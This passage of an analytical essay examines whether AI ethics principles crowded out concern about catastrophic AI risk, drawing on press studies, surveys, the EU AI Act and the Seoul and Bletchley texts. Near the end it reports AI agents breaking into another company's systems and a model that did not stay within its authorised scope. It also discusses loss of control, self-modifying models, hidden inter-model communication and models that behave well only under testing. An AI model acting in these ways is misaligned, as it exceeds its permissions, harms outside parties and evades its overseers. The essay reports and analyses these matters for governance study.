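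One fear on the list was that people would lose control of powerful AI systems, and the share of AI articles expressing it was more than three times as large in the last years of the series as in the 1980s. The newspaper published far more about AI after 2009, so the number of such articles grew even faster. A fear that Fast and Horvitz called "absence of appropriate ethics" became more common too. Worry about control and worry about ethics were rising together just before the boom, which is hard to explain if they were competing for a fixed amount of space.

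However, workers in this study applied the "ethics" label when a paragraph described harm from AI that lacked ethical reasoning. One such paragraph, from 2015, reported Musk and Hawking's fear that machines would soon make decisions like people but "don't have morality". Fast and Horvitz attributed the rise partly to existential worries, so the two measures overlapped. Most of the principles documents were instead about the conduct of the people who build and use AI. Extending the series past 2016 with a single "ethics" label would therefore combine two subjects.

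The trend also rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. Because the numbers were small, Fast and Horvitz counted a fear whenever any of the three workers ticked it. They checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, and found that about 81 per cent of the paragraphs it selected expressed the fear. If the rule worked equally well for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. That would not explain the growth unless the mistakes were concentrated in the later years. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the newspaper labels and ran it on Reddit comments, where it found a similar rise between 2010 and 2015.

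The series ends a few months before the Partnership on AI began and the White House published its report, so it shows the alarm that the principles might have reduced but not how that alarm changed afterward.

Later studies of the press cover some of the missing years but address other questions. *AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020) examined how the media portrayed the ethical issues of AI. It observed that coverage of these issues grew as the technology became more prominent. According to NC State's *How We Write About AI Ethics* (2020), the study concluded that reporters were handling a complex set of questions well but could improve. That conclusion concerns the quality of stories on ethics, so it can't show how many stories about extinction newspapers would otherwise have printed.

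*Media's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a study of three American newspapers from 2014 to 2023, found that negative coverage concentrated on ethical concerns such as privacy and surveillance. Coverage would follow this pattern if attention to ethics had crowded out attention to catastrophe, but the study covers only 166 articles, an average of between five and six a year from each newspaper. With so few articles, one eventful week could change a whole year's result.

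### What Americans worried about in June 2018

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in the month Google published its principles. Zhang and Dafoe were both at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, and they asked about present harms as well as catastrophe. Each respondent received five of thirteen problems at random, estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it.

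Respondents ranked four problems highest: surveillance that violates privacy, fake and harmful content online, cyber attacks, and data privacy. A middle group, rated about seven percentage points less likely on average, included biased hiring software and "value alignment", the problem of AI making decisions that go against its users' values. A third group, about five points lower still, included bias in criminal justice and critical failures of AI systems, which the researchers described as accidents that could kill at least a tenth of humanity.

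The public rated each kind of bias about level with a problem that safety researchers study, so it evidently did not sort these problems into ethics and catastrophe. Americans were also more worried about privacy than about fairness, whereas the principles documents mention fairness more often. Zhang and Dafoe noted that the media were covering the top four problems widely at the time, and 2018 was also the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. News events seem more likely than statements of principle to have influenced these answers.

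Some concern about advanced AI remained. Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Twelve per cent of respondents expected its effect on humanity to be extremely bad, possibly leading to extinction, and another 22 per cent expected it to be bad on balance. Twenty-six per cent expected a good outcome. The 12 per cent figure overstates how many expected extinction, because people could choose that answer with a lesser disaster in mind.

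When respondents compared fifteen global risks over the next ten years, they rated harm from AI among the less likely and less severe. This is a little surprising, because the median respondent thought there was a 54 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people might expect the technology within ten years and the harm later. They also warned against taking the probabilities literally, since the average answers implied that about eight of the fifteen disasters would happen within a decade.

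These results come from a single month, so they can't show whether concern was rising or falling. A 2015 poll that Fast and Horvitz cite found that one in three people believed the rise of AI threatened humanity. The two pessimistic answers in 2018 also add up to about a third, but the questions were different, so the match may be a coincidence.

One survey result gives some support to the idea that principles reassured people. Zhang and Dafoe found that 41 per cent of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 26 per cent for the federal government. The Partnership on AI also did relatively well, though about a fifth of respondents said they did not know. Promises from these bodies could plausibly have calmed the people who trusted them. But 82 per cent agreed that AI and robots require careful management,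 which does not suggest complacency, although some of them could have believed that this was already happening.

The survey also complicates the view, which Zhang and Dafoe attribute to Crawford, that fear of advanced AI is found mainly among men privileged enough not to face AI's present harms. In their data, 25 per cent of women supported developing high-level machine intelligence, compared with 39 per cent of men.

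### What researchers published

Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of AI safety and AI ethics papers at the conferences they studied: 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. If AI ethics had drawn researchers away from AI safety, the gap might have been larger. Their count probably understates safety research, because they included two conferences devoted to AI ethics and only one devoted to secure and trustworthy machine learning, and they left out preprints, which according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are a common outlet for new safety work. But many of the papers they counted as safety have nothing to do with catastrophe.

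A bigger problem is that the count starts in 2020, after most of the principles documents had appeared. Suppose a hundred young researchers were interested in catastrophic risk in 2016 and forty of them had moved into fairness research by 2019. A count beginning in 2020 would include sixty safety researchers and forty ethics researchers, with no sign that the forty had moved.

Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people. That would be some difficulty for the transmission account, which relies on contacts that last. But most of this dependence arises because a few people write papers with a great many others, and it would appear between almost any two groups in the same network of co-authors. In that network, 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between a safety author and an ethics author ran through the best-connected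 1 per cent of authors. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. For the best-connected 5 per cent, the figures were 88.1 per cent with the real labels and 86.4 per cent with random ones.

The safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined mention AI ethics more often than the ethics papers mention AI safety. Among the ethics papers that mention safety, 5.5 per cent reject the other field's framing, compared with 0.9 per cent of the safety papers that mention ethics. The imbalance in mentions might arise if ethics had become the dominant field, since people in a smaller field often have to explain how their work relates to the larger one. But safety researchers may just mention bias in passing when they list the problems of AI, and most of the references on both sides are superficial. The collection runs to July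 2025, and these percentages pool all its years, so they can't show whether the imbalance began during the boom.

### Who got the money

Competition for money is the easiest kind to imagine, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the quarrel between the fields as partly a struggle over funding and say funding may be one of the main causes of open hostility, but they did not measure it.

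It is unclear whether grants for work on existential risk rose or fell between 2016 and 2020. Even in a complete list of grants, a falling share for existential risk would not show that ethics had displaced it. If grants for AI ethics had risen from $5 million to $50 million while those for existential risk stayed at $10 million, the share for existential risk would have fallen from two thirds to one sixth even though its funding had not changed. Ethics would have displaced it only if funders who had meant to pay for work on catastrophe chose ethics instead.

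The few known cases show no clear pattern. Musk's grants came before the boom. Good Ventures and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund both funded Zhang and Dafoe's survey, so a fund for AI ethics helped an institute known for its work on existential risk ask Americans about human extinction. The fund had also made a grant for further surveys. This one project is very little evidence about total funding.

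### An experiment on the opposite complaint

Many critics of existential-risk talk have also assumed that attention is a fixed quantity. In 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. People interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* likewise thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing issues.

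Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants in the first and third, in February and June 2024, were American, and the second, in May, had equal numbers of Americans and Britons. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

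Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, participants rated only what AI might cause or be capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question confused how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

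| Rating | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (scale of 1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks without consistently making them less worried about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the last row, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The correction was needed because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Participants in every group also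 thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

Hoes does not seem to have favoured this result. According to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary that welcomed the finding, she called existential fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. In the University of Zurich's press release, she said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

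#### Why the experiment runs in the wrong direction

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction reduces worry about present harms. The displacement account claims the reverse, that talk of present harms, or the sight of somebody dealing with them, reduced worry about extinction. This could be true even if talk of extinction does not reduce worry about present harms. People encounter biased decisions, fake images and job losses in the news or in their own lives, so a few headlines about extinction are unlikely to make them forget these harms. Worry about extinction is weaker and less grounded in everyday experience, so it may be easier to reduce.

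One group in the experiment read only about immediate harms, so its ratings come closer to testing the displacement account. The article plots these ratings but reports no statistical test of whether the headlines lowered the group's concern about extinction. The data are public, so other researchers could run this test.

Such a study would still not test the effect of reassurance, because none of the groups learned that a company or a government had adopted principles and was taking care of the problem. A more direct experiment would give half the participants a summary of, say, the OECD principles, and then ask everyone how urgently governments should act against catastrophic AI risk. If those who read the summary thought action was less urgent, that would be the evidence the displacement account most obviously lacks.

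The experiment weakens the assumption that people have a fixed amount of concern. If they did, the headlines about existential risk would have lowered concern about something else, but in the first experiment they also raised worry about immediate harms. Perhaps a frightening story about AI makes people more suspicious of AI in general.

But a participant can raise every rating at once, while a minister who spends an hour on facial recognition cannot spend that hour on superintelligence. Newspaper pages, committee agendas and research budgets are also limited. Hoes and Gilardi's first two experiments included a ranking task, in which one risk can move up only if another moves down. They dropped it from the third and based their conclusion on the ratings. The result is therefore fairly good evidence about what people feel and much weaker evidence about how institutions divide their time.

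### Why a fall in attention would not be enough

None of these sources establishes that attention to catastrophic AI risk fell after 2016. Even if a better press series showed a decline, it would be hard to attribute that decline to the principles. Attention might have fallen anyway because the first alarm faded, few new events revived it, scandals over privacy and biased software gave reporters fresher stories, or people tired of a subject that is unpleasant and hard to picture. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because several causes would produce the same pattern in the data.

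Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give some reasons to take the last cause seriously. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have practical experience of which messages fail, but also a stake in the answer. If they are right, interest in extinction would probably have faded after 2015 even without the ethics principles.

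The choice of measure can also create an apparent fall. If a newspaper printed 100 articles about AI in one year and 10 mentioned loss of control, then printed 400 a few years later and 20 mentioned it, the share would have fallen from 10 to 5 per cent while the number mentioning it doubled. The lower share alone would therefore be poor evidence of displacement.

Comparing countries might separate the causes. Suppose that mentions of catastrophe fell from 10 to 6 per cent of AI coverage in a country whose government adopted principles in 2018, and from 10 to 7 per cent in a similar country that adopted none. Fading alarm and worldwide scandals would have affected both, so the principles might account for the extra percentage point. This method assumes that coverage in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because a country whose government writes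 AI principles probably already has an unusually active debate about AI.

It would also be hard to find a country that the boom did not reach, because many governments and companies published within about two years of each other and English-language newspapers reported on documents from everywhere. The influence could even have run the other way, if officials found it easier to agree on modest principles once the fear of superintelligence had subsided. Dates might help show which came first. If parliamentary questions about catastrophic risk dropped in the months after each government adopted its principles, and not before, fading interest would be a less convincing explanation.

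## What the principles became after 2020

Four later texts drew on the principles but also address disasters that the older documents hardly mentioned. The European Union's AI Act refers to the 2019 ethics guidelines, and three international texts from 2023 and 2024 reuse much of the principles' vocabulary. Most of the material on disasters came from outside the principles, though some of the people who supplied it had also worked on them.

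### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the High-Level Expert Group had finished its guidelines. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, officials derived the law's requirements for high-risk AI from those guidelines. Both cover many of the same subjects, including human oversight, record-keeping, transparency and robustness. A company selling software to screen job applicants could ignore the guidelines in 2019, but the Act would require it to follow the new rules. The Commission did not wait for the repeated public breaches that Wagner had thought would have to come first.

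The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mentions the guidelines in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law without imposing duties. The recital lists the group's seven principles, calls them non-binding and suggests them as a basis for codes of conduct. It describes human oversight as people's ability to control an AI system appropriately. It also includes "long-term impacts on the individual, society and democracy", which in Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms is a concern about distant effects rather than extreme ones. Nothing from the 2019 footnote on superintelligence appears in the recital.

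The 2021 proposal also had a gap that mattered more for catastrophic risk. It regulated AI by use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants and almost none for spam filters. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no single use. If a laboratory sold access to one model to 5,000 firms and ten of them used it to screen applicants, those ten would have duties under the proposal, although they could not examine how the laboratory trained the model. Nobody would have to check whether the model could help someone make a weapon, because no firm sells it for that purpose.

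### Who pressed for rules on general-purpose models

*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) traces how lawmakers closed the gap. The Future of Life Institute and others pointed it out in the public consultation of August 2021. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states' governments, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France, which took over the chair in 2022, proposed specific rules. The Council agreed on some obligations for providers late that year, as ChatGPT was becoming famous. In June 2023 the European Parliament added tiered rules for the underlying models, and negotiators reconciled the two positions in December.

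Uuk has an interest in this version of events, since he heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute and helped to shape the provisions. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter in the Commission, remembers the period differently. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* summarises an interview in which he said that ChatGPT arrived when the Council was a week from finishing its text, and that it created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios". The two accounts are compatible. The *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* dates from 4 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so the institute was lobbying on the Act early, but Uuk himself writes that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore".

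The Council's first move was not clearly a step towards regulation. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about existential risk write, called it a "double-edged sword". On its own, the change would let companies avoid safety assessments for the systems that most needed them. But it also made it possible to regulate those systems later without burdening everyone else.

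The Future of Life Institute's published arguments were mostly about how fast software spreads and about fairness to business. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), the institute reasoned that software can spread to new areas faster than the EU can pass laws, so the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default and make their creators share responsibility with European companies. A later paper from the institute (2022) cited a warning by ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, that leaving these systems out could stifle innovation. Avin and Belfield had argued with similar restraint in 2019.

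Critics who focused on present harms wanted the same change. The AI Now Institute published a brief with Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and others, and more than 50 people and institutions signed it. They argued that general-purpose models had already caused wide-ranging harm, which the firms using the models could not fix by themselves. They warned that without this change, a developer might sell a model with a legal disclaimer and leave its customers responsible for risks that only the developer could reduce. They also warned against narrow tests that companies could treat as a formality.

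This is close to the incompletely theorised agreement that Stix and Maas recommended, since the institute and these critics wanted duties on the original developers for different reasons. It did not require a joint committee or shared principles, and there is no sign that the two groups coordinated. Both still took their demands to the same negotiations, which is some evidence against the claim that one concern must crowd out the other.

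Industry was the main opponent. In a 2022 statement on its website, BSA, a software trade association, objected that the French proposal would regulate a whole technology instead of high-risk situations, and said that developers could not realistically assess every possible use before release. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, accused technology companies of weakening the Act's safety obligations through covert groups and experts they had funded. The Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) added that the Council had left the hard questions about general-purpose systems for the Commission to settle later. The resistance continued into the autumn of 2023. After French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives that October, Germany's economy minister called for "innovation-friendly" rules,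 according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

The law that emerged requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Providers of open-source models have lighter duties. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Uuk describes systemic risks as those that could affect a whole society, such as help with large cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

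If the displacement account is right, we would expect laws to cover the same subjects as the principles, and rules on catastrophic risk to come late, after an outside shock. The order of events fits this. But the EU has long regulated products by their intended use, so the Commission might have written the same proposal without any guidelines.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

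The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. More than twenty companies have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that large companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the text, as well as a letter from the American mission to the EU opposing the code. An important difference from the voluntary principles of 2018 is that companies that decline to sign the code must still obey the Act.

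The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Uuk reports that the office has more than 125 staff, a unit for the risks of the most capable models, and a panel of 60 independent experts who must not have ties to providers. Two months is too short to judge whether the office will use its powers against a large company.

Meanwhile, the European Union has delayed the rules that descend most directly from the guidelines. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act before most of the high-risk requirements took effect. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes its main changes as later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and more enforcement powers for the AI Office. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission can therefore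 already act against a laboratory that fails to test a dangerous model, while a firm selling biased hiring software has until at least December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements. In 2019 the expert group had made fairness one of its seven requirements and mentioned superintelligence only in a footnote. The delay probably has more to do with how many companies the high-risk rules affect than with any judgement about which harms are worse, but it shows that including a concern in the principles did not guarantee it priority in law.

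### Bletchley, Hiroshima and Seoul

The international texts are easier to compare with the earlier principles because their drafters kept some of the old wording. At a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China, India and the United States, agreed on a declaration. The same year the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. In May 2024, sixteen companies made commitments at a summit in Seoul. The table compares these texts with the OECD's 2019 text on four subjects.

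| Subject | OECD, 2019 | Bletchley, 2023 | Hiroshima, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Capacity for human determination", as an example of a safeguard | "Appropriate human oversight"; also names "issues of control" as a source of substantial risk | No general clause; developers should look for models that copy themselves or train others | No clause by that name |
| Accountability | Those who build or run AI answer for its proper functioning, according to their roles | In a list of concerns; also transparency about plans to deal with harmful capabilities | Public reports on each significant release; internal risk policies | Assign roles and resources; publish how the company carries out its commitments |
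| Testing | Manage risk in every phase; governments should consider controlled environments for trials | Safety testing and evaluations by developers of frontier AI | Internal and independent tests, particularly before release | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| Thresholds | None | None | None | Define intolerable risk in advance, and do not develop or deploy a model that exceeds it |

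The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) largely puts the old material and the new in separate paragraphs. One paragraph lists human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias and privacy, much as Jobin and colleagues might have summarised their 84 documents. The next is about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. It warns of misuse, of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and of harm that could be "serious, even catastrophic". The signatories call all the subjects in the first paragraph "critically important", but their plan for further work covers only frontier risk. A British minister reported to Parliament that summit participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing.

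The older list may have helped the new paragraph to pass, because a government mainly interested in development or discrimination could sign a text that recognised its concerns. But no record of the negotiations shows that anyone needed this persuasion, and diplomats would probably have copied familiar language from earlier agreements anyway.

The clearest borrowing from the OECD principles is in the G7's Hiroshima code. OECD members had agreed in 2019 that people should be able to trace a system's "datasets, processes and decisions". The same three nouns appear in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in a passage that also asks developers to avoid "unreasonable risks", another phrase close to the OECD's. The G7 says the code builds on the OECD principles, but the code adds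 a list of dangers that has no counterpart in them. The list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes bias, privacy and threats to democracy, and its last item is a chain reaction that could affect a whole city.

The OECD text had a limited influence here. It supplied a structure and a recognised starting point, but the list of dangers came from elsewhere. Those dangers were quickly written into binding law. The AI Act's recital on systemic risk repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control and much of the Hiroshima list, including the chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The Act contains one recital drawn from the ethics guidelines and another drawn from the frontier agreements of 2023, and only the second mentions loss of control.

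#### What a threshold adds

In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework that defines which severe risks would be intolerable, how it will measure them, and what it will do if a model comes too close to posing them. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy the model. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold for intolerable risk.

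For example, a company might promise not to release a model that doubles novices' success at a harmless laboratory task resembling a step in making a weapon. In its test, 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model, and 25 of another 100 succeed with it, which is above the limit of 20. The company then adds filters and repeats the test. This time 14 succeed, so it may release the model. Engineers applying Google's 2018 principle on unfair bias had no comparable number.

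The White House's milestones and the special reviews in the IEEE's first draft were earlier versions of this idea, but neither required anyone to stop. The Seoul commitments add a consequence, though each company still chooses its own threshold, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its government. The governments made a weaker promise. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes*, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds.

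The other Seoul promises, which include red teaming, rewards for reporting weaknesses and protection against theft, resemble Avin and Belfield's advice to Brussels and the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Computer security already used most of these measures, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the promises came from the researchers' publications. It does suggest that those publications were a likelier source than the ethics guidelines. Some companies had already published frameworks, since in its announcement the UK government asked for them from those that had not.

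Five of the six companies that started the Partnership on AI were among the sixteen signatories: Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook). IBM is the most surprising, because in 2017 it had declared that its systems would not realistically attain independent agency. But it could have signed without changing its mind, since the commitments also cover misuse by people.

### People who worked on both

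Several people who had taken part in the earlier bodies later worked on these texts or in the institutions around them. In August 2021 the Commission consulted the public on the AI Act, which was a proposed law rather than a list of values. Six researchers from or connected with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk responded with *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They included Belfield, who had advised the expert group on its draft guidelines, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had sat on the IEEE's committee on general principles. Whittlestone and Maas had each co-written a paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns.

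Paul Christiano is the best example in government. He was one of the six members of the IEEE's AGI committee in 2016, and in April 2024 the US Commerce Department made him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Asilomar principles, chaired the international scientific report on AI safety that Britain commissioned at Bletchley. He was also one of the chairs who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. In industry, Jack Clark, who had been in the OECD's expert group, co-founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, a director of the Partnership on AI in 2017, leads the company, which signed the Seoul commitments.

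These careers show that the same people moved through both sets of institutions, which the separate-tracks account does not predict. They are weaker evidence that the first set led to the second. Christiano's technical research is a much more likely reason for his appointment than seven pages in an IEEE draft, and Bengio was one of the world's best-known AI researchers before the Asilomar meeting. Most of them were already worried about advanced AI when they joined. An official who first heard of the problem on an ethics committee and later wrote a rule about it would be better evidence of influence, but nobody on this list did that.

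The organisations did find their earlier work useful as a credential. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023), a list of demands for the final negotiations, introduced the institute as the creator of one of the earliest and most influential sets of AI principles. It then asked for outside assessment of general-purpose systems and for an AI Office. The Asilomar principles contain neither proposal, but they may have helped the institute get a hearing.

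### Voluntary limits in 2025 and 2026

Campaigners returned to red lines, a term that the European expert group had deleted in 2019. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a coalition launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments for enforceable limits on unacceptable uses and behaviours of AI. That December, one of its organisers, the think tank The Future Society, held a meeting in London for 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from the OECD, UNESCO, national safety institutes and AI companies.

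The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups participants' proposals under seven headings, including loss of control, the safety of children, lethal weapons and human rights. For loss of control, they suggested banning models from updating their own weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) while running. A model that could do so might soon differ from the one testers had approved. Other proposals would ban hidden communication between models and deny them direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial services.

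Not everyone agreed with the proposals, and the participants acknowledged several obstacles. AI already helps companies improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. A model might behave well only during testing. Governments would probably claim exemptions for national security, and no universal rule on loss of control could work without both the United States and China. Companies might also lobby or withdraw their services, a more forceful version of the pressure Metzinger described in 2019.

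More modestly, the group suggested that regulators measure whether companies keep to their own safety frameworks. Within three months, Anthropic showed the limits of this idea by loosening its own framework. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If other companies adopted the same condition, two evenly matched companies would never pause, even though a close race is when both are most tempted to cut corners.

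Anthropic had made a similar promise in Seoul, but under the Seoul text, companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they publish their reasons. A company can therefore weaken its promise not to develop a dangerous model without breaking the agreement. Google had used the same freedom when it deleted its weapons pledge in 2025. In the same month as the policy change, though, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its leaders evidently considered some voluntary limits less negotiable than others.

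OpenAI provides evidence on the other side, since it announced restrictions on a model that crossed a threshold it had written down in advance. On 1 September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework, and said that only a small group of testers would have access to the full capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the release of a successor that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Both decisions came after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and that incident may have mattered more than the threshold.

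On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor is an advance on most of the 2016–2020 principles, whose issuers usually judged their own compliance. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and the company principles of 2018 were also morally binding at most.

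The word in the accord's title would have been hard to imagine there in 2016, when the White House wrote that fears of superintelligence should have little impact on policy. On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Most governments had no official assigned to the subject during the boom. The accord does not give Clayton the power to penalize companies that break it.
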